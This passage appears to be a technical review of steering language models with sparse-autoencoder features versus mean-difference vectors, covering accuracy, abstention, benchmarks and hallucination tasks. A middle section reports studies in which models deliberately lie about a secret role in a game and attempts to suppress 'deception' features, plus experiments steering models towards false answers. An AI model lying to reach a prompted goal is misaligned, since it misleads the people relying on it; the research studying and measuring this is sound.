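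The edited model still got 37% of the questions wrong, and it probably gave most of those wrong answers with more confidence than before. The edit slightly helps a user who sees only the chosen option, but it could easily hurt one who uses the model's probabilities to decide when to check an answer. The pattern was the same in Gemma, where entropy fell by 47% and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The difference between confidence and accuracy is clearest for the features that passed the entropy-only screen, because removing them lowered entropy by about as much as removing the 55 features did, but accuracy collapsed.

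Patel and colleagues also removed random features, matched in number at each layer and screened in the same way. In Llama this left accuracy at 61.96% and entropy at 0.818, so neither the screening nor the number of features explains the gain. But removing the random features hardly changed the output, which suggests it was a much weaker edit. The control doesn't show what an equally strong edit along unrelated directions would do.

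The gain carried over to other tests. With the same features and no new screening, Llama's accuracy rose by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 0.70 points on RACE, a reading comprehension test. Gemma's rose by 0.23 and 0.63 points, respectively. Entropy fell in all four cases, much more in Llama than in Gemma.

### Using features to abstain

Patel and colleagues obtained a much larger rise in accuracy without editing the model. They trained a classifier on three confounded features from layer 18 of Llama to predict whether the model's answer was right, and kept only answers with a predicted chance of at least 60%. This left answers to 52.8% of the questions, and 81.3% of those answers were right, compared with 61.9% of all answers.

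The classifier withheld nearly 2,000 wrong answers and more than 1,300 right ones, but it didn't improve any answer. Wrong answers fell from 2,674 to about 694, and correct answers fell from 4,347 to about 3,015. That may be a good trade where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it isn't evidence that steering with these features would turn wrong answers into right ones.

When given "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama answered 91.2% of the questions and got 63.7% of those right. At a similar coverage of 89.6%, the classifier reached 66.0% accuracy, 2.3 points higher. The classifier's larger gains come from withholding many more answers.

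Abstention may not need a sparse autoencoder. The three features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, while the entropy of the model's output, which is available without an autoencoder, reached 0.805. The two uses of the features may also conflict. Removing confounded features raises accuracy by a point but shrinks the differences in entropy that could help identify wrong answers. Entropy might still rank the answers correctly after the edit, but anyone who wants both benefits would need to check.

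### Recovering facts after fine-tuning

The largest gains in accuracy from editing a single feature have come in models that researchers had first made worse. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't already know, which earlier work had linked to more hallucination. They sorted questions about people, places and works by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures, from entirely known to entirely unknown facts. The more unknown facts a mixture contained, the fewer test questions the model answered correctly.

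MoRFI tests whether the average activation of each feature in the model's middle layer consistently rises or falls as the proportion of unknown facts in the mixture increases. It repeats this test on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and keeps only features that rank among the 1,000 largest consistent changes every time. This left between 160 and 713 rising or falling features per model. The researchers then added or subtracted each feature's decoder direction in the most damaged model, tuned the strength for the 40 that helped most, and ranked the results by accuracy.

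| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With the best single feature | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

The gains are 3.6 to 6.2 percentage points, which Dimakopoulos and colleagues mostly report as relative improvements of up to 40%. They close about two fifths of the gap to the model trained on known facts for Llama and Mistral, and one fifth for Gemma. These scores come from the questions used to choose the features and steering strengths. The same settings worked almost as well on held-out questions, where the average relative gain was 21.2%, compared with 23.0% on the original questions. Steering with control features whose activations did not change across the mixtures mostly lowered accuracy.

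The model had to write the right name rather than pick it from a list. Most of the facts it recovered were ones it could plausibly still have stored, since the model trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% of the questions that steering corrected right. A caption in the paper describes this range as the share of lost accuracy that steering restored, but the accuracies in the table show that the share restored was much smaller.

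The results only partly fit the explanation that fine-tuning moved a feature away from its useful level and steering moved it back. In Llama and Mistral, the best edit subtracted a feature that had already become less active as the share of unknown facts grew, so it pushed the model further in the same direction as fine-tuning. Where an edit did reverse the change, it moved the feature well past its level in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that their features may not be the mechanism of forgetting, and suggest that later layers can recover the stored facts from a range of altered states.

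The gains were also concentrated in a few kinds of question. For one Llama feature, more than half of the recovered answers were countries of origin, and countries and capitals made up another sixth. Subtracting this feature, whose description mentions cities and countries, produced the gains. Adding another feature with a geographical description helped with the same kinds of question. The descriptions correctly indicated which subject would be affected, but not whether to add or subtract the feature.

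MoRFI gives the clearest evidence so far that steering with one feature can increase the number of correct factual answers. However, Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered only models whose factual recall they had damaged through fine-tuning, so they knew the cause of the damage. An ordinary model may get a question wrong because it never learned the answer, in which case there is no stored fact to recover. Steering with single features mostly worked better than subtracting the average shift across all features, which suggests that much of that shift was irrelevant or harmful to recall.

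### Features labelled as deception

Another approach is to start from features whose labels mention deception, rather than search for errors. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did this in Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features from the company Goodfire. They mainly studied why models sometimes claim to be conscious, and found that suppressing features for deception and roleplay made such claims more common. To see whether the features affect honesty more generally, they also tested them on TruthfulQA.

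They steered with random groups of the features, setting each feature in a group to between −0.6 and −0.4 to suppress it, or between 0.4 and 0.6 to amplify it. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 question categories where they could compare the two.

Berg and colleagues report no score for the unsteered model, so the experiment doesn't show that suppression made the answers more truthful. The model scored 44% with suppression. If it would have scored 30% without steering, suppression helped. If it would have scored 44% anyway, suppression had no effect and amplification caused the whole difference between the two conditions. If it would have scored 60%, both edits made the answers less truthful, amplification more so. Both edits may have done harm, because 44% would be a surprisingly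 low unsteered score for an improved 70-billion-parameter model. Vicuna, a much smaller and older model, gave truthful answers 55.6% of the time before Li and colleagues steered it, and the best model in the original TruthfulQA study scored 58%. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the studies used different prompts and judges.

Berg and colleagues also had a language model label every answer as either "truthful" or "deceptive", although honest mistakes, evasive replies and garbled sentences fit neither label well. They didn't test random features on TruthfulQA. The gap between 44% and 20% shows that the direction of the edit matters, but the gap could as easily come from greater damage to the text in one direction as from a change in honesty.

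In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception features on deliberate lies. They wrote a transcript of a party game in which the model is secretly the leader of one faction and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players ask directly which faction it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

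In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 Goodfire features whose labels related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, whether they set the features to −1 or +1. By contrast, the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas when they used a feature for bananas. Steering with features related to identity often produced repetitive, incoherent text.

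DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their samples were small. With only a handful of games, they might have missed an edit that cut the rate of lying from 100% to 80%. In a Gemma 2 model, they also found that four features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, but one labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

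The third study uses "deception" in yet another sense. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3 4B a random string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string, so even an open refusal to share it counted as deception.

They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they traced which features influenced the reply and kept 112 that could reverse it when steered. They then steered with the ten that appeared most often in their 100 prompts, changing each by five times its original activation. Amplification raised a feature to six times its original value, and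 suppression lowered it to minus four times that value.

Suppressing the ten features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it, and never made it withhold the string where it had revealed it. Amplifying them made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, as intended, but also made it reveal the string in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. If the model originally withheld the string in more than about 30% of cases, amplification reduced withholding overall, because more cases switched to revealing than to withholding.

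### Tasks, labels or disruption

| Study | What counts as deception | Suppressing the features | Amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | A false answer to a TruthfulQA question | 44% truthful | 20% truthful |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lying about one's role in a game | Lying continued | Lying continued |
| Lim and colleagues | Keeping a string secret when told to | All secrets revealed | Half of the withheld secrets revealed, and a fifth of the revealed ones withheld |

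Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Berg and DeLeeuw used the same model and features from the same company, and both tested a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried higher settings than Berg and colleagues, so weak steering is unlikely to explain their failure, unless the effect depends on editing several features together. The tasks clearly differ in why the model gives a false answer. On TruthfulQA it repeats a common misconception without being prompted to deceive anyone, whereas in the game, lying helps it reach the goal set by the prompt. An edit could affect one kind of false answer and not the other, just as the classifiers that Ying and colleagues trained on several kinds of falsehood failed on sycophantic lying.

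The two studies also measure different things. An average over 817 questions can show a modest effect, but a single question about the model's faction shows one only if the edit is strong enough to reverse the answer. An edit could therefore make the lie less likely in every game and still leave the model lying in nearly all of them.

Herbster and colleagues used a probe direction to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest under pressure, so steering can reduce deliberate lying in this model. Their scenarios differed from the game, but their result makes it more likely that DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the wrong features than that no edit could have worked.

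The labels are one reason to doubt the features, because a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond mainly to stories and news reports about deception. A model that says "I am a snail" isn't writing about deception, which could explain why the Gemma features were inactive. The feature that fired during the lies was about secrecy. In the transcoder study, the two most influential features were also labelled as secrets and as obscuring information. Suppressing both made the model reveal every withheld string, compared with 45.8% for pairs drawn from the other eight. Features for concealment may therefore be better candidates than features for deception, at least when a model is withholding information. None of these studies tested this idea on the game in Llama.

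Lim and colleagues chose features partly by how they affected the reply, which may be another reason the results were stronger. It also makes the results less surprising, because features that had already reversed some replies were likely to reverse others.

General disruption to the model probably explains some of the findings too. Keeping a secret requires the model to follow an earlier instruction when a user asks it to do the opposite, and any edit that makes it less likely to follow that instruction could make it reveal the secret string. That would explain why the model revealed half of the secrets when the features were amplified, which is hard to explain if the features simply represent deception. Damage to the model can also be scored as deception, because a garbled reply doesn't contain the string and so counts as withholding it. The random controls don't show how many secrets an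 arbitrary edit of that size would reveal, because Lim and colleagues drew them from the same list of deception features instead of using features unrelated to secrecy.

Disruption is a less convincing explanation for suppression's effect in the transcoder study. The model has to copy the string from the prompt to reveal it, and badly damaged text would seldom do that. Suppression also never made the model hide a string it had revealed without suppression, as random damage sometimes would. For TruthfulQA, disruption remains a possible explanation for the effects in both directions until someone runs the unsteered model with the same prompts and judge.

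## How the two methods rank on general steering benchmarks

Most direct comparisons between SAE features and mean-difference directions test whether a vector can make a model write about a chosen topic or in a chosen tone, not whether it can make answers more factual. In the best known, AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared both methods with prompting, probes and several kinds of training. SAE features did badly enough that later papers set out to show that researchers had been choosing the wrong features.

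### How AxBench scores a text

AxBench's main test covers 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Wu and colleagues steered the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models at two layers each. They used 144 examples per concept, some containing it and some not, to compute the mean difference and train the probe. The SAE feature needed no examples, because each concept was already the label of a feature.

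The steered model then answers ordinary requests that usually have nothing to do with the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 1, 2 and 2 is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example in which they strengthened a feature for China and asked the larger model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge rated the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, which gives a harmonic mean of 0, compared with an ordinary average of 1.

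An answer with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2, because each of its three ratings is at least 1. The share of answers that scored above zero is therefore between half the average score and the full average score. For an average of 0.239, that is between 12% and 24% of the answers. The table applies this calculation to the average scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Method | Average steering score | Answers scoring above zero |
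|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to steer | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| SAE feature with the highest AUROC | 0.157 | 8–16% |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 5–10% |

The mean-difference direction outperformed the SAE feature, but at least three quarters of the answers produced with it still scored zero. A prompt telling the model to include the concept worked far better than either method.

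The mean difference's lead over the SAE feature also depended on the layer. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which includes steering scores, the mean difference scored 0.297 at the earlier layer of the smaller model, against 0.177 for the SAE feature, and 0.322 against 0.191 in the larger model. At the later layer, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 in the smaller model and 0.158 against 0.140 in the larger one. Moving the mean difference to the later layer therefore lowered its score about as much as replacing it with an SAE feature at the earlier layer in the smaller model, and more in the larger one.

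When Wu and colleagues compared the methods concept by concept, the mean difference had a win rate of 58.7% against the SAE feature, so the SAE feature did as well or better for a large minority of concepts. ReFT-r1 had a win rate of 81.8% against the SAE feature. Both win rates are from the paper's results table, and its text gives slightly higher ones.

### A good detector that steers badly

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect the concept in a text. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.942, the probe 0.940 and the SAE feature 0.695. The mean difference and the probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the mean difference's steering score was 2.4 times the probe's.

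The probe may rely on coordinates that later layers don't use, as in the two-dimensional example. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each method and concept, so a shorter edit doesn't explain the probe's weakness here. It could explain some of the weakness in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, where the probe's edit was shorter.

The SAE features are weak at detecting the concepts in their labels, so some labels may be wrong. Steering with a mislabelled feature would insert something other than the intended concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possible weakness in their test. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in the labelled examples, the steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than before. Wrong labels therefore can't be the whole problem, unless the features that best detect a concept are generally not the ones that can insert it.

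Choosing features by their effect on the output raises the benchmark score. SAE features filtered by Arad and colleagues' output score did much better than the mean difference at both layers tested in the larger model, though the filter also excludes some concepts. Stanford NLP also lists a 2026 entry, SAELogits, which scored 0.351 but was tested only at the later of those two layers.

### Vectors trained to steer

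Like the mean-difference method, ReFT-r1 adds a single vector to the model's activations and learns it from the same labelled examples. The mean-difference method compares activations the model has already computed, while ReFT-r1 uses gradient descent to adjust its vector so that adding it raises the probability the model assigns to example answers containing the concept. The vector's direction must also work as a detector, because training sets the size of the edit from the activation's projection onto it.

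Training the vector this way raised the score from 0.239 to 0.543. The mean difference is therefore well below the best single vector for inserting a topic, and a feature that beats it may still be mediocre. Later trained vectors score higher, and one on the leaderboard averages 0.720 across the same four settings. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, has scores for only two of the four settings. It averages 0.917 on those two, slightly above prompting at 0.903.

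Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also argues that mean differences steer worse than vectors learned by gradient descent. He sees no reason to regard mean differences or SAE directions as more natural than trained vectors, and he challenges the idea that a direction stands for one property. In his main experiment, he trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each worked for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

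If ordinary steering vectors behaved like this, raising the strength might produce a different behaviour rather than more of the same. But Hewitt's vectors were trained to have this property, so the experiments show that such directions exist but don't show whether they are common. Mean-difference and SAE directions would need their own tests at several strengths.

### The reply with supervised labels

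In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, arguing that sparse autoencoders had done badly largely because of how researchers had labelled and selected the features. They replaced labels from a language model with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fired. If the share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then scored each pairing of a feature and a tag as

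F = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts with the tag that the feature correctly identified, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of posts without the tag that it wrongly flagged. With w = 1 this is the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. Jørgensen and Hansen made w depend on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their setting gives a w of about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses.

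This changes which features rank highest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature flags 80 of them and 20 other posts, while a second flags only 50 of them and no others. The first has the higher ordinary F1 score, 0.80 to 0.67. With a w of 10, its score falls to about 0.42 and the second ranks higher. The method therefore favours features that fire on little besides the topic, even if they miss many posts about it. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this suits their data because people often leave a secondary topic out of their tags, which makes some correct predictions look like false alarms. In a later run, though, the ordinary F1 score also seemed to work well.

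The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then clamped each feature at layer 17 or 32 of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and rated the answers as in AxBench.

On several forums, the features scored below prompting but about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The features came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from less fluent text and from instructions the model failed to follow. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

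Two of their checks support the result. They steered with 100 randomly chosen features under the original labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so their procedure doesn't give high scores to every feature. They also tuned their method only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums provided a fairer test. Scores improved at both layers.

### What the reply leaves open

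According to Wu and colleagues, AxBench chose a steering strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one strength for all features, and present choosing a strength for each feature as a change. They did tune more thoroughly than AxBench, but this probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

The new concepts were also short, familiar tags such as "baseball" or "alcohol", unlike many labels written by language models. Prompting, which doesn't use the autoencoder, also scored higher on these concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. Some of the features' improvement may therefore come from easier concepts rather than better selection. Easier concepts can't explain all of it, because the features closed most of their gap with prompting on the concept rating.

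Keeping only the best pairs makes the test easier in another way. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and the method could drop any tag that none of them matched well. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether good features exist. But someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't replace it with one that has a better feature.

The comparison with LoRA has a similar weakness, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and wasn't measured again on the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't test the mean difference on the tags, although they had what they needed to subtract the average activation on posts without a tag from the average on posts with it. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so the mean difference might have too. The reply shows that well-chosen SAE features can steer much better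 than AxBench suggested, but it doesn't show that they steer better than a mean difference.

Selecting a feature this way also requires labels, and one of the main attractions of a sparse autoencoder is that it needs none. Anyone with enough tagged posts to do this could use them to compute a mean difference or train a vector, without an autoencoder. The selection method may not work on every model. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well when they tried it with a public set of autoencoders.

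Some of the disagreement may also come from the language model used as the judge. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature for Spain, the model wrote code with a comment and a greeting in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for including the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another.

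### Combining many features

AxBench and the reply both steer with one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combines a hundred or more features and compares the result with a mean-difference direction on the same tasks. It tests Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B on sentiment, on making text less toxic, and on knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

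Given text that shows the desired behaviour and text that doesn't, they score every feature by how differently it behaves on the two, and combine the highest-scoring ones into

v = Σ z̄⁺d − Σ z̄⁻d

The first sum covers features that are more active on the desired text, each weighted by its average activation there, z̄⁺. The second covers features that are more active on the other text, each weighted by its average activation there, z̄⁻. In both sums, d is the feature's decoder direction.

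Liu and colleagues' vector resembles a mean difference with most of its terms removed, but it weights the features differently. A feature that averages 5 on the desired text and 4 on the other text contributes 1 to the mean difference, the same as a feature that averages 1 and 0. In Liu and colleagues' vector, the first feature counts five times as much as the second.

Liu and colleagues argue that choosing features by score alone misses some useful ones, because when an autoencoder splits one concept into several similar features, some of them may score low even though they would steer well. Their method, neighbour-integrated feature selection, takes features in rank order as seeds and adds each seed along with its closest neighbours, judged by the cosine similarity of their directions. It considers only reasonably high-ranked features as neighbours and stops when the set is full. Each neighbour's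 weight is multiplied by its cosine similarity to the closest seed, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of its usual weight.

To show that the usual choice of the top 100 features isn't the best possible, they kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the top 100. This is weak evidence on its own, since the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one by luck. The results on the three tasks are more informative. The table gives success rates as percentages, with ranges covering four ways of scoring the features.

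| Model and task | No steering | Mean difference | Probe | SAE features | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
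| Gemma, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

Even without neighbours, the combined SAE features beat the mean difference in five of the six rows, whichever way Liu and colleagues scored the features. The exception was knowledge conflicts in Gemma, where the mean difference was slightly ahead of every version, with or without neighbours, though by less than the variation between runs. Adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average.

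Some of the advantage may come from stronger edits that also damage the text. On sentiment in Llama, one way of scoring features raised the success rate to 59.7% but lowered the fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while the mean difference lowered it only to 4.37. But damage doesn't explain the best result. Features chosen by mutual information reached a 65.6% success rate with a fluency score of 4.26, while the probe reached only 47.6% with a similar fluency score of 4.30.

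The probe also did better here than in AxBench. It beat the mean difference on all three Llama tasks and on sentiment in Gemma, but had almost no effect on knowledge conflicts or toxicity in Gemma. A probe direction can therefore steer well, but the probe's accuracy as a detector does little to predict when it will. Liu and colleagues didn't run their method on AxBench, so it isn't clear whether combining features would reverse the ranking there too.

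*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also reports that SAE features do better than the mean difference on school mathematics problems, but only equally well on instructions about the form of an answer, such as writing in JSON. Its SAE method reduces the steering strength as the model writes, and it was more stable and gave finer control than either a mean difference or an SAE edit of constant strength. A mean difference could use the same decay just as easily, so a fair ranking of the two vectors would apply it to both.

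### Steering with single neurons

If SAE features are attractive because their vectors are interpretable, some of the model's own neurons may already provide suitable vectors. Much like an SAE feature, a neuron in a feedforward layer has one part that responds to the context and another that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Researchers had mostly set single neurons aside because many respond to several unrelated things, which is one of the reasons they built sparse autoencoders.

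In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with the output vectors of selected neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples or a trained dictionary. Steering with these vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

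This comparison covers changes in behaviour, so it does not rank the methods on factual accuracy. It does weaken the case for training a sparse autoencoder just to get a readable steering vector. In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap also report that models store each fact across many neurons. If so, steering a single neuron might push a model towards a topic or a habit, but it is unlikely to supply a missing fact.

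### Inserting a topic and making an answer true

A fixed vector suits inserting a topic, because every answer needs much the same change, but making answers true requires a different change for each question, such as towards "Canberra" for the capital of Australia and "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada.

A topic can also appear almost anywhere in an answer, in many different words. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" but added a warning about drinking too much. This scored 1.5 out of 2. Without the warning, the answer would have been just as correct but scored 0, because it wouldn't have mentioned alcohol. In AxBench, an unsteered model that answers every question perfectly gets almost no credit.

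The judge can also reward false answers, because none of its three ratings measures accuracy. A method can therefore rise in the ranking while making a model's answers less true. When the model was steered towards Formula 1 and asked for a verse of a well-known pop song, it invented lines about pole position and the starting grid. This answer scored 1 on all three ratings and 1 overall. When steered towards ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney grew up among finches and sparrows in Argentina. That answer still scored 1 for following the instruction, and it scored 0 overall only because the judge did not count the birds as ornithology.

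AxBench's finding that the mean difference steers better than a probe direction also has support from a factual test. Li and colleagues found the same for LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, even after tuning the strength of each direction. There is less reason to expect AxBench's ranking of SAE features to carry over to factual steering, partly because every concept on its list was originally a feature's label. An SAE may have no single feature for truth, but researchers can compute a mean difference for any property they can label.

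## Direct comparisons on hallucination tasks

At least five studies have tested an SAE method against a mean-difference vector on the same hallucination task, and the SAE method scored higher in all five. This is only limited support for using SAE features to steer towards factual answers, partly because two of the studies steered the model towards false answers.

*Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) both study steering in language models. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers towards true answers. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) concern Whisper, OpenAI's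 speech recognition model, which sometimes transcribes speech from recordings that contain only noise.

| Study | Model and test | How the SAE vector was made | What the score counts | No steering | Mean difference | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SAE-RSV | Llama 3 8B, 50 open questions | Mean difference, adjusted with features chosen by description | False answers (aim: more) | 2% | 10% | 18% |
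| He and colleagues, SAE-SSV | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthGen statements | Features chosen by classifiers, then trained | False answers (aim: more) | Not given | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| He and colleagues, sparse representation steering | Gemma 2 2B, 200 TruthfulQA questions | Features that fire on only one side of the contrast | Truth score (aim: higher) | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Aparin and colleagues, AudioSAE | Whisper small, three sets of noise | 100 features with the largest classifier weights | Noise taken for speech (aim: less) | 37% | 22% | 12% |
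| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper steering | Whisper small, 26,963 noise clips | 25 features with the largest classifier weights | Noise taken for speech (aim: less) | 72.6% | 65.6% | 14.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper steering | Whisper large-v3, same clips | 10 features with the largest classifier weights | Noise taken for speech (aim: less) | 86.9% | 82.4% | 29.0% |

Making a model's answers false is much easier than making them true. Almost any change to a name or date will make a correct answer wrong, so an edit can do this without using any knowledge of the subject. Correcting a wrong answer requires one particular name or date. A vector that is good at making answers false may therefore be useless for making them true, even with its sign reversed.

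### Cleaning a mean difference with SAE features

Wang and colleagues wanted to improve mean-difference vectors computed from few examples, which tend to pick up irrelevant properties of the text. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, paired each with a hallucinated and an accurate answer, and computed the mean difference v at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. Their method, SAE-RSV, changes v in two ways.

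To remove noise, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the 90 features that were more active on the hallucinated examples. The model classified 88 of them as irrelevant to hallucination, including one for punctuation marks. The noise vector n is the average of those 88 features' decoder directions, with more weight on the more active features.

To add what the examples had missed, they searched the rest of the dictionary, about 65,000 features, for descriptions similar to those of the two relevant features and unlike those of the 88 rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted 16 of the best 30 candidates, and the average of their decoder directions is the useful vector u. The final vector for hallucination was

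v′ = 3v − 6n + 6u

Without steering, the model gave false answers to one of the 50 test questions, compared with five under the mean difference and nine under SAE-RSV. The four-question gap is weak evidence that SAE-RSV steers more effectively. Even if SAE-RSV produced false answers on all five questions where the mean difference did, plus four more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight. The evidence is stronger across all five behaviours in the study, which also include sycophancy and accepting correction. The mean difference produced the target behaviour on 114 of 250 questions, and SAE-RSV on 141.

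Removing the noise accounts for little of the gain on hallucination. Subtracting n alone raised the number of false answers from five to six, while adding u alone raised it to eight. The small effect of subtracting n is surprising if 88 of the 90 features were harmful noise. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, weight each feature by its average activation on one class of text, not by its contribution to the mean difference. The subtraction can therefore remove too much of one feature and too little of another.

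SAE-RSV's vector contains the mean difference, so its results don't show that SAE features steer better than a mean difference. The study also tested a method that steers with SAE features alone, which produced three false answers, two fewer than the mean difference did. Over all five behaviours, this method averaged 39.2%, compared with 45.6% for the mean difference and 37.6% for no steering. Wang and colleagues didn't test the useful vector u by itself, which would have shown how well the 16 added features steer without the mean difference.

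The tuning also favoured SAE-RSV. The mean difference had one setting, its strength, which the researchers raised as far as they could without spoiling the text. SAE-RSV kept that strength and added three more settings, tuned separately for each behaviour. For accepting correction, they report 25 combinations of two of these settings. The mean difference scored 86%, the average combination 90.4% and the best one 98%, which is the score they give for SAE-RSV in their main results. They don't mention using separate questions to choose the settings, so part of the reported gain probably comes from picking the best of many noisy scores.

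It is also unclear whether both methods used the same training format. Wang and colleagues found that steering worked much better when they put the example answer in the user's message instead of the model's reply. Their illustration labels the better format SAE-RSV and the older one CAA, the name of the mean-difference method. If the baseline did use the older format, some of the gain comes from the change in format rather than from sparse autoencoders.

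One of their examples shows that a counted hallucination can be minor. A test question asked whether the Spanish founded the first European settlement in the Americas on the island of Neverland in 1493. With SAE-RSV, the model correctly replied that Neverland is fictional but dated the real settlement on Hispaniola to 1498. This answer counted as a success. With the mean difference, the model dated the settlement of La Navidad to December 1493, and the paper calls this answer accurate. Columbus's men built La Navidad in December 1492, so both answers contained a false date.

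### Training the vector

He et al. compared their method, SAE-SSV, with mean-difference steering and Inference-Time Intervention on TruthGen, a set of paired true and false statements. They again steered towards falsehood. SAE-SSV produced more false answers than the better baseline in all three models tested, by 2.9 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 7.1 in Gemma 2 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 2 9B. It also damaged the text less. In the Llama model, text entropy, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped by 0.24 with SAE-SSV and by 1.10 with mean-difference steering.

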